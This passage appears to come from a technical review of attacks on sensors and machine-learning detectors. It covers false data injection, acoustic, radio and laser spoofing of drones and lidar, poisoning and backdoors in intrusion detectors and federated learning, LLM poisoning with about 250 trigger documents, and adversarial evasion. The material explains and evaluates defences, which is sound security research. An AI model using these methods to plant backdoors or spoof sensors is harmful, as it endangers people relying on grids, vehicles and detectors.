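These attacks are hard to carry out. The attacker must know $H$, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the electrical properties of its lines. The connections change with maintenance and outages, and normally only the control center has the current layout. The attacker must also alter the right meters, or their data on the way to the control center, and many meters sit in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues note that experienced operators might notice something odd even when the software raises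 no alarm. Their proof covers only a simplified, linear model of the grid.

Later research has weakened two of these limits. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) constructs attacks from recorded measurements instead of a known $H$. This can work because normal readings move together only in the ways that $H$ allows, so a long enough record reveals those patterns.

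Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the problem to the nonlinear equations that govern real alternating-current grids. The physically possible readings form a curved surface in the space of conceivable readings, and the residual measures the distance to that surface. An attacker who moves the readings along the surface keeps the residual small. Xiao and Weng trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to find such moves without a model of the particular grid. An ordinary autoencoder could produce readings off the surface, so they built the general form of the power equations into theirs. They still needed historical readings, and they tested the method on simulated grids with 14 to 200 junctions.

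### Checks that add new information

The same algebra shows which meters to protect. If the attacker can't change the third thermometer, its entry in $a$ must be zero, which forces $c$ to be zero too. One protected thermometer is therefore enough to rule out a perfectly hidden attack. The water pipes need two protected meters because there are two unknowns. With only the main's meter protected, an attacker could still report 8 and 2 in the branches, which add up to the correct 10. In general, the protected meters must determine the whole state by themselves, so an operator needs at least $n$ of them, which can be expensive in a large grid.

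Learned models of how sensors vary together often miss the same false readings as the residual test. A detector based on an autoencoder raises an alarm when it can't reconstruct a set of readings accurately. Xiao and Weng argue that such detectors also fail when the false readings are physically consistent, because the network reconstructs them just as well as real ones. A model that follows readings over time could detect three thermometers jumping by 6 degrees in a minute. If the attacker raised the readings by 0.05 degrees a minute, the same change would take two hours and look much like afternoon warming.

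Adding a different kind of sensor makes falsified readings harder to hide. If three thermometers show a room warming by 6 degrees on a cold day while the heater's electricity meter shows no consumption, something is probably wrong. To hide the attack, the attacker would also have to make the meter show a plausible amount of consumption. A fourth thermometer of the same make would add much less protection, because whatever worked on the first three would probably work on it too.

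Such checks suit drones because their motion follows well-known physical laws. *VIMU* (2025) uses a detailed model of a drone's propulsion and aerodynamics to detect false sensor data and help the drone recover stable flight. In a September conference talk, Isaacson (2026) described a simpler check on the location that drones must broadcast. Radio signals weaken with distance, so if a drone reports that it is 100 meters away but is really 400 meters away, its signal should arrive with about one-sixteenth of the expected power. Preliminary simulations suggest that this comparison can expose a false location. A drone could counter it by transmitting more strongly, but it would be hard to match the expected power at several receivers in different places.

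### Why encryption doesn't help against a lamp

An attacker can also falsify a reading without tampering with the device or its data, by warming the thermometer's probe with a lamp. Encryption hides a message from others on the network, and authentication shows that it came from a particular device and hasn't been altered since, but neither shows that the measurement was right. If the lamp warms the probe to 26 °C while the room stays cooler, the thermometer still sends a reading of 26 °C with a valid signature.

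The same problem affects more complex sensors. The University of Florida (2026) reported that heat sources can hide real obstacles from thermal cameras on robots and drones, or make false ones appear. The weaknesses lie in how the cameras adjust contrast, calibrate themselves and focus heat through their lenses, so the false image forms inside the camera, before any encryption. According to heise online's *Study*, the researchers also developed signal processing that can detect and suppress suspicious heat patterns.

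### Sound against motion sensors and microphones

Many motion sensors contain a tiny mass on springs. Sound near the springs' natural frequency makes the mass vibrate, and the sensor reports movement that isn't happening. *Siren Song* (2025), which describes attacks on virtual and mixed reality headsets, models the measured acceleration as a sum:

$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_0 s_a(t)$$

where $s(t)$ is the true acceleration, $s_a(t)$ is the part caused by sound, and $A_0$ reflects how much the sound weakens on its way.

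The vibration is much faster than ordinary movement, but the sensor only samples it at intervals. At 1,000 samples a second, a vibration of 7,001 cycles a second goes through seven full cycles and one-thousandth of another between samples. The samples therefore trace a slow sway of one cycle a second, which the software treats as real motion.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to make a drone follow the wrong person. The drone's camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses a motion sensor to keep the picture steady. False motion readings make the gimbal turn, which shifts the picture, and the tracking software may then lock on to someone else nearby.

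On a test bench, a loudspeaker about 10 centimeters below the gimbal produced around 110 decibels. Five tracking programs switched to the wrong person in 84% of trials on average. In flight, the researchers used a vibrating transducer attached to the gimbal, with its electronics also on board. The drone's built-in tracker then switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials, and in 80% it either switched or lost its target.

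The main result, a 79.1% switching rate, is an average over eleven sets of tests, only one of which took place in flight. The experiment therefore didn't show that someone on the ground could redirect a passing drone with a loudspeaker. Li and colleagues cite earlier acoustic attacks at distances between 10 centimeters and 7.6 meters. They think special ultrasonic emitters or lasers could reach beyond 100 meters, but they didn't test this.

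Manufacturers could shield the motion sensor from sound or improve its electronics, although either would probably mean redesigning the gimbal. Software could instead check whether movement in the camera's picture matches the motion sensor's readings. Li and colleagues consider this promising but warn that an attacker could manipulate the picture too, and they give no detection rate. In their simulations, doubling the frame rate to 60 per second made the attack less effective, because the picture shifted less between frames. More advanced trackers did not help. Those that recognize people by appearance switched to the other person more often, because they found that person when a simpler tracker might have lost both.

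Microphones have a related weakness. Their circuits aren't perfectly linear, so two strong tones can combine into a third at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 25,000 and 26,000 hertz, both too high for people to hear, can leave a 1,000-hertz tone in the recording. An attacker can use this effect to send a voice assistant a command that nobody in the room hears. A filter that blocks ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier helps, but it has to be in the hardware because the recording already contains an ordinary audible sound when software receives it.

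### Radio interference against thermometers and cameras

Any wire can act as an antenna, so a radio signal of the right frequency creates a small voltage in the wire between a sensor and its processor. The processor treats this voltage as part of the measurement. On a drone, this could make a healthy battery seem too hot, causing the battery's thermal protection to shut it down.

Rezaee, Köhler and Rasmussen (2025), in *Ripple*, found a way to detect this attack with software alone. When a drone moves, even by a few millimeters while hovering, the strength of the attacker's signal at the drone fluctuates rapidly, whereas a real battery temperature doesn't. The method succeeded more than 98% of the time, even when the attack changed the reading by only 2 °C. However, it depends on movement, so it wouldn't protect a thermometer on a wall. It also wouldn't detect the use of a lamp to falsify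 the reading, because a lamp warms the probe as smoothly as the air does.

Electromagnetic signals can corrupt a camera's pictures through the cable that carries its pixel values. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used a signal generator, an amplifier and an antenna to add noise and colored stripes to a small camera's pictures. Such damage can make image recognition miss people or vehicles. The researchers tested distances of 5 to 20 centimeters with up to 5 watts, and no longer saw stripes at 20 centimeters. Doubling the distance takes roughly four times the power.

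Their defense uses pixels that the manufacturer has shielded from light. Many cameras have these for calibration, and their values should barely change whatever the camera is looking at. If the values suddenly vary, the cause must be inside the electronics. On one of the four sensors tested, the defense at its best threshold missed 2.7% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal ones. The rates for the other three sensors were between 0.9% and 4.2%.

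At 30 frames a second, a 2.7% false-positive rate means almost one false alarm a second. Zhang and colleagues suggest requiring several suspicious frames before raising an alarm. They also calculate that the chance of an attacker evading detection for a full second is $0.027^{30}$, or practically zero. This assumes the frames are independent, but a signal too weak to trigger the detector in one frame will probably be too weak in the next. More convincingly, the detector responded even to signals that left barely visible stripes. They tested only a plain sine wave, so it's unclear how well the method would work against a signal designed to spare the shielded pixels.

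Learned detectors did slightly better than the simple threshold, with nearly perfect results. But the neural network took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second, which allows only 0.033 seconds. The threshold took 0.000135 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its main practical obstacle is that most manufacturers don't let users read the shielded pixels, so the researchers had to imitate them by covering ordinary ones.

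Acoustic and radio attacks on sensors typically have a short range and need bulky, expensive equipment, according to the review *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025).

### Lasers against lidar

Lidar, which many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings in three dimensions, can be attacked from much farther away. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances. An attacker's laser can add false reflections, which make the sensor detect objects that aren't there, or overwhelm the real ones, which hides objects from the sensor.

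Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera and aims lasers at it from up to 110 meters away. A person drove the car toward the device at up to 60 kilometers an hour, past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 kilometers an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 meters away, which is about the distance the car needs to stop even if it brakes instantly.

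Some newer lidars vary the spacing between pulses so that they can recognize their own reflections. This form of authentication helps because the lidar emits the signal it measures, whereas a thermometer has no such signal to check. In stationary tests, the older attack removed at most 20% of the points these lidars measured, but a modified version timed to the lidar's scan removed at least 96%.

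The modified attack was less clearly successful on the road. At 60 to 70 meters, it hid the pedestrian every time, while the software always detected the pedestrian without an attack. At 20 to 30 meters and 60 kilometers an hour, it succeeded 50% of the time, but the software missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack. Stronger authentication would require more laser pulses, which could endanger people's eyes or reduce the lidar's range.

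The researchers also attacked a vehicle while it drove itself. At up to 5 kilometers an hour, it crashed into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. In another test, at up to 15 kilometers an hour, it stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist. The researchers did not test a self-driving vehicle at high speed, so the evidence that the attack could cause a high-speed crash comes from combining separate experiments.

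Lidar attacks can also mislead a robot about its own position. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which moves false points over time, caused position errors in 87.2% of tests on average, compared with 22.8% for an older method that projects a stationary wall.

Randomizing a lidar's pulse timing prevents the attack that creates false objects, because the attacker has to know where the lidar is scanning. Attacks that hide objects don't need such precise timing, but they leave a scattered pattern of points that Sato and colleagues believe software could recognize, though they didn't measure how reliably.

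Cameras and radar can provide a check on false lidar data if the car gives them enough weight. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how a hidden object leads to a collision. The false data must persist, the object must be close, and the lidar must dominate the car's combined picture of the road. Slowing down whenever sensor readings conflict would make a collision less likely, but it would also let an attacker bring traffic to a crawl by falsifying some of the readings.

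## Poisoned training data

False readings can do lasting damage if an operator stores them and later trains a model on them. The model may keep making bad decisions for months after the sensor returns to normal. An attacker doesn't need access to the finished model for this kind of data poisoning, because the operator's own training builds the error into it.

### How one record moves a boundary

Suppose a detector on a home router counts how many new connections a camera opens each minute. Its training data contain three normal minutes, with 2, 3 and 4 connections, and three minutes from an infected camera, with 11, 12 and 13. A simple learning rule averages each group and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, 3 and 12. The detector then flags any minute with more than 7.5 connections.

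An attacker wants a bot that opens 8 connections a minute to go unnoticed. Tampering with a single record is enough, and there are three ways to do it:

| Tampering | Records labeled normal | Records labeled attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4 | 11, 12, 13 | 7.5 |
| Flip one label | 2, 3, 4, 11 | 12, 13 | 8.75 |
| Inject one record | 2, 3, 4, 9 | 11, 12, 13 | 8.25 |
| Alter one record but keep its correct label | 2, 3, 4 | 20, 12, 13 | 9 |

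An attacker can flip a label only with access to the labels or to the system that assigns them. Injecting a record may require only a hijacked camera that opens nine harmless connections a minute while the detector is learning what is normal. The infected camera in the last row was attacking, but the attacker made it unusually noisy for one minute. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the label is correct, so checking the labels won't reveal it.

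Real detectors use dozens of measurements, so their boundary is a surface rather than a single number. Poisoning works on them in the same way, because changing a training record can change which parameters fit best.

### Bad detectors and hidden triggers

Some attackers want a model to perform badly overall. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, October 2026) counts this as an attack on availability. An attack on integrity might instead make a detector miss one type of botnet while still catching the rest. This is harder to notice because overall accuracy barely changes.

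A backdoor is harder still to find, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) planted one in a detector that keeps learning new attacks. To avoid forgetting older attacks, the detector stores a small sample of past traffic and retrains on it at every update. The researchers changed the packet timing in some of the stored records and labeled them harmless. That timing is the trigger, and an attacker could reproduce it in live traffic by pacing the packets.

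When the store held 1% of each class of traffic, the detector's overall accuracy was 99.92% with the attack and 99.95% without it, but the detector classified almost all attack traffic with the trigger as harmless. The success rate was 95 to 100% in six of nine tests, and the researchers' estimation method gave impossible rates above 100% in the other three. When they instead flipped every label in the store, accuracy fell to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. Both attacks assume that the attacker can write to the store, and the traffic came from an ordinary computer network, not IoT devices.

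### A problem with two levels

An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible has to predict how the operator's training will respond to each change. This gives an optimization problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poisoned data, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. On the inner level, the operator trains as usual, finding the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimize the loss $L$ on the whole dataset. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the poisoned data to maximize the harm $A$ that these parameters cause. For an availability attack, $A$ could be the error rate on all traffic. For a backdoor, it could be the share of triggered attacks that get through, minus a penalty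 for any loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

In the camera example, suppose the bot opens 10 connections a minute and a filter rejects any supposedly normal record above 9. The attacker then needs 15 extra records of 9 to raise the threshold to 10. Without the filter, three extra records of 14 would be enough.

An attacker can't work out by hand which records would most damage a large model, and testing every possible set would mean retraining the model each time. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov poisoned a type of classifier called a support vector machine by using gradients, which show how a small change in a record would affect the model's errors. The IoT studies below mostly use random label flips or noise instead, so they may understate the damage a careful attacker could do.

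### Four detectors with poisoned data

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, April 2026) compared four common kinds of model, namely logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a deep neural network. Logistic regression separates the data with one flat boundary. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

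The researchers used three public datasets. CICIoT2023 covers 105 devices and 33 types of attack, Edge-IIoTset covers industrial equipment, and N-BaIoT contains traffic from devices infected with Mirai and another botnet, Bashlite. On clean CICIoT2023 data, the random forest was right 99.29% of the time, gradient boosting 99.06% and logistic regression 83.88%. On N-BaIoT, gradient boosting reached 99.96%, the random forest 91.54% and logistic regression 90.30%. On Edge-IIoTset, the neural network and both tree models scored around 99%.

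Flipped labels did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the two tree-based models lost less, though still a notable amount. Altering attack records to resemble normal traffic again made logistic regression and the neural network do much worse on CICIoT2023, but it had little effect on the other two datasets. Randomly generated outliers did less damage.

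Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the records they poisoned, and their text doesn't give the exact loss for each model. The 40% figure is therefore hard to interpret, since a loss of that size would be alarming if they had flipped 5% of the labels but unsurprising if they had flipped half. The ranking of the models is more useful, and it makes sense because a few wrong labels may change the output of some trees in a forest without changing the vote, whereas every record affects logistic regression's single boundary.

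Accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. Even without poisoning, the random forest had 99.29% accuracy on CICIoT2023 but an F1 score of only 74.24%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the detector catches. An attacker who poisoned only the training data for a rare type of attack might hardly change the accuracy.

### Detectors that keep learning

Some detectors update with every new record instead of training once on a fixed dataset. This helps them adapt to concept drift, the gradual change in traffic as devices and attacks evolve, but it also lets poisoned records take effect immediately.

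Nwokoye and colleagues tested five such models, all based on decision trees, on the IoTID20 dataset. They also tried a defense called adversarial training, which adds deliberately manipulated examples to the training data. After any poisoning had taken place, their program made an extra copy of the data with the same kind of tampering and trained on both versions. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy without the defense and then with it:

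| Model | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% → 11.2% | 28.6% → 15.3% | 5.5% → 90.6% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% → 42.9% | 19.1% → 29.6% | 5.8% → 54.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% → 12.3% | 83.9% → 7.6% | 5.8% → 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% → 5.8% | 94.2% → 5.8% | 5.8% → 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% → 94.2% | 94.2% → 5.8% | 5.8% → 70.3% |

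Nwokoye and colleagues emphasize that the defense restored one model's accuracy to 90.6% when every label was wrong. But it cut that model's accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2% when there was no attack. With 40% of the labels flipped, a more plausible attack, the defense helped one model and hurt the other four.

This is likely because there are only two labels, so flipping a wrong label makes it right. The defender's extra copies are correct if the attacker has flipped every label, but wrong if the attacker has done nothing. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of how adversarial training would work against an attacker whose method the defender doesn't know.

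The undefended results have a problem too. On clean data, several models achieved 94.2% accuracy and 0.888 precision, exactly what a model would get by always guessing the more common class. Always guessing the other class would give the 5.8%. Some of these detectors had apparently not learned to tell the classes apart even before poisoning, so poisoning could not take that ability away.

Nwokoye and colleagues also added noise of up to 10% of each measurement's range while leaving the labels correct. This mostly did little harm, but with 40% of the records altered, Leveraging Bagging fell from 89.4% to 60.7%. Adversarial training brought it back to 90.4%. Yet with all the records altered, the undefended model scored 94.2%, and Adaptive Random Forest improved from 94.2% to 98.1% with 40% altered. The runs need repeating because the results are so erratic, but the researchers leave that to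 later work.

They also checked whether concept drift alarms could reveal poisoning. In the flipped-label tests, no alarm coincided with a poisoned record. In one noise test, 1 of 24 alarms did. Even with no flipped labels, three of the undefended models set off 13 alarms each, so an operator couldn't treat such an alarm as evidence of an attack.

### One bad device in a shared model

Federated learning trains one shared model on many devices without collecting their raw data. A server sends out the current model, each device trains it on its own records and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. An attacker who controls a device can poison its local records or send a made-up update.

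Take a single parameter, and suppose nine honest devices each propose to change it by 1.0 while a hijacked one proposes −20. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 1.0 - 20}{10} = -1.1$$

so one device has reversed the direction of learning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant who knows the other updates can force any weighted average to any value. To get −5 here, the attacker would send −59.

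The early defenses replaced the mean with something less sensitive to extremes:

- The median takes the middle value for each parameter. In the example it is 1.0.
- The trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server expects. With $f = 1$, the result is again 1.0.
- Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one complete update. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbors among the $n$ updates, and chooses the lowest. Here each honest update scores 0 and the attacker's scores $7 \times 21^2 = 3{,}087$.

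Krum ignores distant updates to guard against attackers who work together. If every distance counted, some attackers could send extreme values to shift the center of all the updates, and another could place its own update exactly there and be selected. A later version, multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead of using only one.

### When honest devices differ

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all honest participants draw their data from the same source. A doorbell camera and a factory sensor collect different data, so their honest updates can point in different directions.

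*Fall of Empires* (2019) shows with a small example how this defeats the median. Three honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest device but has the opposite sign to the honest mean. The attackers' values are obvious outliers, but they still shift the median. *SpectralKrum* (2025) makes the more general point that with varied data, honest updates already differ almost enough to look suspicious, which leaves little room to filter out attacks.

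*FedTether* (Al-Masri, November 2026) measured the effect using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ten simulated devices, three of them malicious, had different mixes of images. The "stealthy" attackers sent small changes that stayed within the normal spread of updates, while the "loud" ones sent large random noise.

| Rule | Accuracy, stealthy attack | Accuracy, loud attack |
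|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 72.4% |

Random guessing would give 10%. Against the stealthy attack, all three older defenses did worse than no defense, probably because they discarded useful information from honest but unusual devices.

Al-Masri's own rule, FedTether, tries to avoid this by leaving most updates alone. It measures how far each update is from the median and converts the distance into a score $z$ relative to the usual spread. It then multiplies the update's weight by

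$$\gamma = e^{-2\max(0,\; z - 3)}$$

An update with a score of 3 or less keeps its full weight, while one with a score of 4 keeps about 14%. If no update scores above 3, the result is the plain average. Al-Masri did not test attackers who know the rule and keep their scores below 3, or who work together to move the median.

Multi-Krum did much better in a test with industrial IoT traffic. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, October 2026) divided the Edge-IIoTset data among ten simulated oilfield sites. Sharing a model raised the average F1 score across 15 classes from 0.536 to 0.706. When two sites sent reversed and enlarged updates, the score fell to 0.091 with plain averaging but was 0.650 with the trimmed mean and 0.686 with multi-Krum. Multi-Krum also did best against a more sophisticated attack by three sites, though the researchers had designed that attack against their own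 defense, not multi-Krum.

Multi-Krum was robust, but it rejected many updates from atypical sites. It accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites and only 40.7% from the least typical third. Atypical sites are often the ones that have seen rare attacks, so the rule excludes some of the data that make sharing worthwhile.

One response is to mix or average neighboring updates before applying a robust rule, so that they differ less. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), this requires more computation and can reduce the number of attackers the rule tolerates. Aljumaily and colleagues instead had the server compare updates with one computed from a small, trusted dataset. When they used the previous round's average as the reference, attackers gradually gained control of that average, until the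 system was rejecting at least 85% of honest updates.

Even with the trusted reference, backdoors got through every time, because a backdoor needs only a small change that otherwise agrees with honest training. The trimmed mean let only 5.4% of triggered attacks pass. Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor almost completely in five runs and failed completely in the other five.

Voting can also limit the damage. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) had three participants each train 100 decision trees, then combined the votes of all 300. When one participant flipped 60% of its labels, the combined model stayed at 99.96% accuracy because the other participants' 200 trees outvoted the attacker's. The attacker's own trees fell to 84.33%, so a server with a trusted test set could have identified them. With 20% of the labels flipped, they still scored 99.82%, which would make them harder to identify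 this way. These results come from a single simulation, and a backdoor might not lower the attacker's score at all.

### Does the share or the number matter?

A large dataset offers good protection against poisoning when the effect depends only on the share of bad records, as in the camera example. With 3,000 normal records averaging 3 connections, one injected record of 9 connections raises the threshold only from 7.5 to 7.501.

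The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor can stay nearly constant as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing into the training data documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

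The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it. This may be because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it provides no evidence against what the model learns from the poisoned documents. In the camera example, every normal record moves the threshold back. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained finished models further with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

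Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They added a white patch to a corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. The resulting network read patched images of other digits as 7 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

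In the poisoned images, the digits 0 to 4 always appear with the patch, so the network can't tell which of the two means "7". The clean images settle the question, since the same digits without the patch have their ordinary labels. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model of how strongly the trigger works:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how readily the model links the poisoned behavior to the task or the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, the strength would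 be 6%.

In a language model experiment that roughly followed this pattern, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but with 100,000 clean ones added, the model showed the planted behavior in 72% of its responses to the trigger. The backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples to appear. Adding unrelated clean data had little or no such effect in most of the experiments.

These numbers may not apply to IoT detectors. A language model has billions of parameters and can memorize a rare phrase, while a detector may have a few thousand and receive only summary measurements such as packet counts and timing. Normal traffic may well contain something close to the trigger by chance, and those records would weaken the backdoor. Many detectors also use decision trees, which learn differently from neural networks. The digit experiment shows that dilution can strengthen a backdoor in a small network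 too. But none of the IoT studies above varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned records fixed, so operators have no good reason to assume that 250 records would be enough or that a large dataset is safe.

### Tracing, filtering and retraining

A provenance record shows which device produced a piece of data, when it arrived, who labeled it and which models trained on it. If an operator discovers in June that someone hijacked a camera in March, they can use the record to find everything the camera has contributed since the hijacking. But like a valid signature, the record establishes only where the data came from, not whether they are true. The cryptographic audit that Aljumaily and colleagues built also lets a site check that the server included its accepted update, but doesn't prove that the server accepted the right updates.

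Filters can remove records that look extreme, contradict their neighbors or have implausible labels. They work best against crude poisoning and may miss clean-label attacks. A strict filter also removes legitimate records from unusual devices, much as multi-Krum did with the atypical oilfield sites. Clarke and colleagues' results also show that a batch of data that has no effect when tested alone may create a backdoor once the operator mixes it with the rest. Testing a model trained on the combined data would be more reliable, but the test would still need to include the trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know.

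If the operator can identify the poisoned records, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. This takes time and computing power, and Ariffin and colleagues point out that new attacks can go undetected in the meantime. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data is faster and takes less computing power, but Souly and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoors only slowly and at an unpredictable rate. If the operator can't tell which records are bad, the remaining option is to retrain on data from before the break-in. That data won't include attacks that have appeared since, and the operator may not know when the break-in began.

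## Inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them

Evasion attacks alter a model's input during use, sometimes by surprisingly little, so that the model misclassifies it. A detector may classify an attack as normal traffic, or a camera system may classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Training the model on clean data does not prevent these attacks.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a detector on a router takes 100 measurements of a camera's traffic every minute, scaled so that each normally varies by about 1. The detector multiplies each measurement by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. One minute of attack traffic gives a total of 1.5.

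The attacker can change each measurement by at most 0.2. Lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights takes 0.02 off the score each time, so all the changes together take off

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.0$$

The score drops to −0.5 and the alarm does not go off. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.2 ($0.02 \times \sqrt{100}$).

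*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this explanation. If a model has $n$ inputs with an average weight of size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. Models with many inputs are therefore easier to fool. If the detector had 10,000 inputs, about the number of pixels in a very small picture, and an average weight of 0.1, changing each input by 0.002 would shift the score by 2.0.

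A neural network has no single weight for each input, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss instead. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every input by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss. This is called the fast gradient sign method. On pictures of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the digits and a neural network misread 89.4%, although people could still read them.

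The attack works, but evidence contradicts the theory behind it, which assumes that a network behaves like a simple weighted sum near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found more bends in the network's output along the direction of the attack than along a random one.

Those bends also limit how well a single step works, because the gradient is a reliable guide only near the original input. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that on a large collection of photographs, a single step caused errors in 63 to 69% of cases, whether it changed pixel values by 2 or by 32 on a scale of 255.

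Later attacks take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The basic iterative method does this while keeping every input within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Projected gradient descent also starts from a random point within that limit, which helps it avoid getting stuck on weak alterations. In a test on network traffic, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*) found that both methods generally beat the single-step attack. Withstanding the 2014 single-step method is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust.

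The idea of altering inputs so that a model misclassifies them is older than modern neural networks. In its timeline of the field, the research group sAIfer Lab (2025) lists attacks on linear spam filters from 2006 onward.

### Printed patterns

These experiments changed pixel values directly, but an attacker trying to fool a roadside camera has to print the pattern and have the camera photograph it. Very faint changes don't survive this, because an ordinary digital picture records only 256 levels of each color. The camera also photographs the print from different distances and angles, in sun and in rain.

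To cope with this, an attacker can look for a pattern $\delta$ that works on average over many simulated views $t$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J\big(\theta,\, t_i(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

The pattern usually has to be bold enough for people to notice, but they may take it for graffiti. CyberDefenders' *Adversarial AI and Machine Learning*, a training company's guide, describes a 2018 experiment in which a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier misclassify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in video from a passing car. The experiment tested only the classifier, and a complete car might also use a map. Unlike a laser or loudspeaker aimed at a sensor, a sticker leaves the camera working properly, so a check on the camera's electronics wouldn't find a fault.

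### Traffic that must still do its work

Network traffic is harder to alter than a picture. A detector usually receives features, which are summary measurements that software calculates from the packets. The attacker can change these features only by changing the packets.

For example, suppose an attack sends 10 packets in 2 seconds, which is 5 packets a second. A gradient step might increase both the duration and the packet rate but leave the number of packets unchanged. No real traffic can have that combination of values, so the attacker can't use the result.

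In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four conditions for a usable alteration. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still do what the attacker wants. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any filtering before it reaches the model. Even a permitted change can have side effects. For example, delaying packets to lengthen a connection also lowers the packet rate, which may help the attacker or reveal the attack.

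The second condition protects against floods, because a bot that slows to the pace of a normal camera sends too little traffic to cause a flood by itself, though its operator could compensate with more bots. It helps less against someone stealing a few passwords, who loses little by going slowly.

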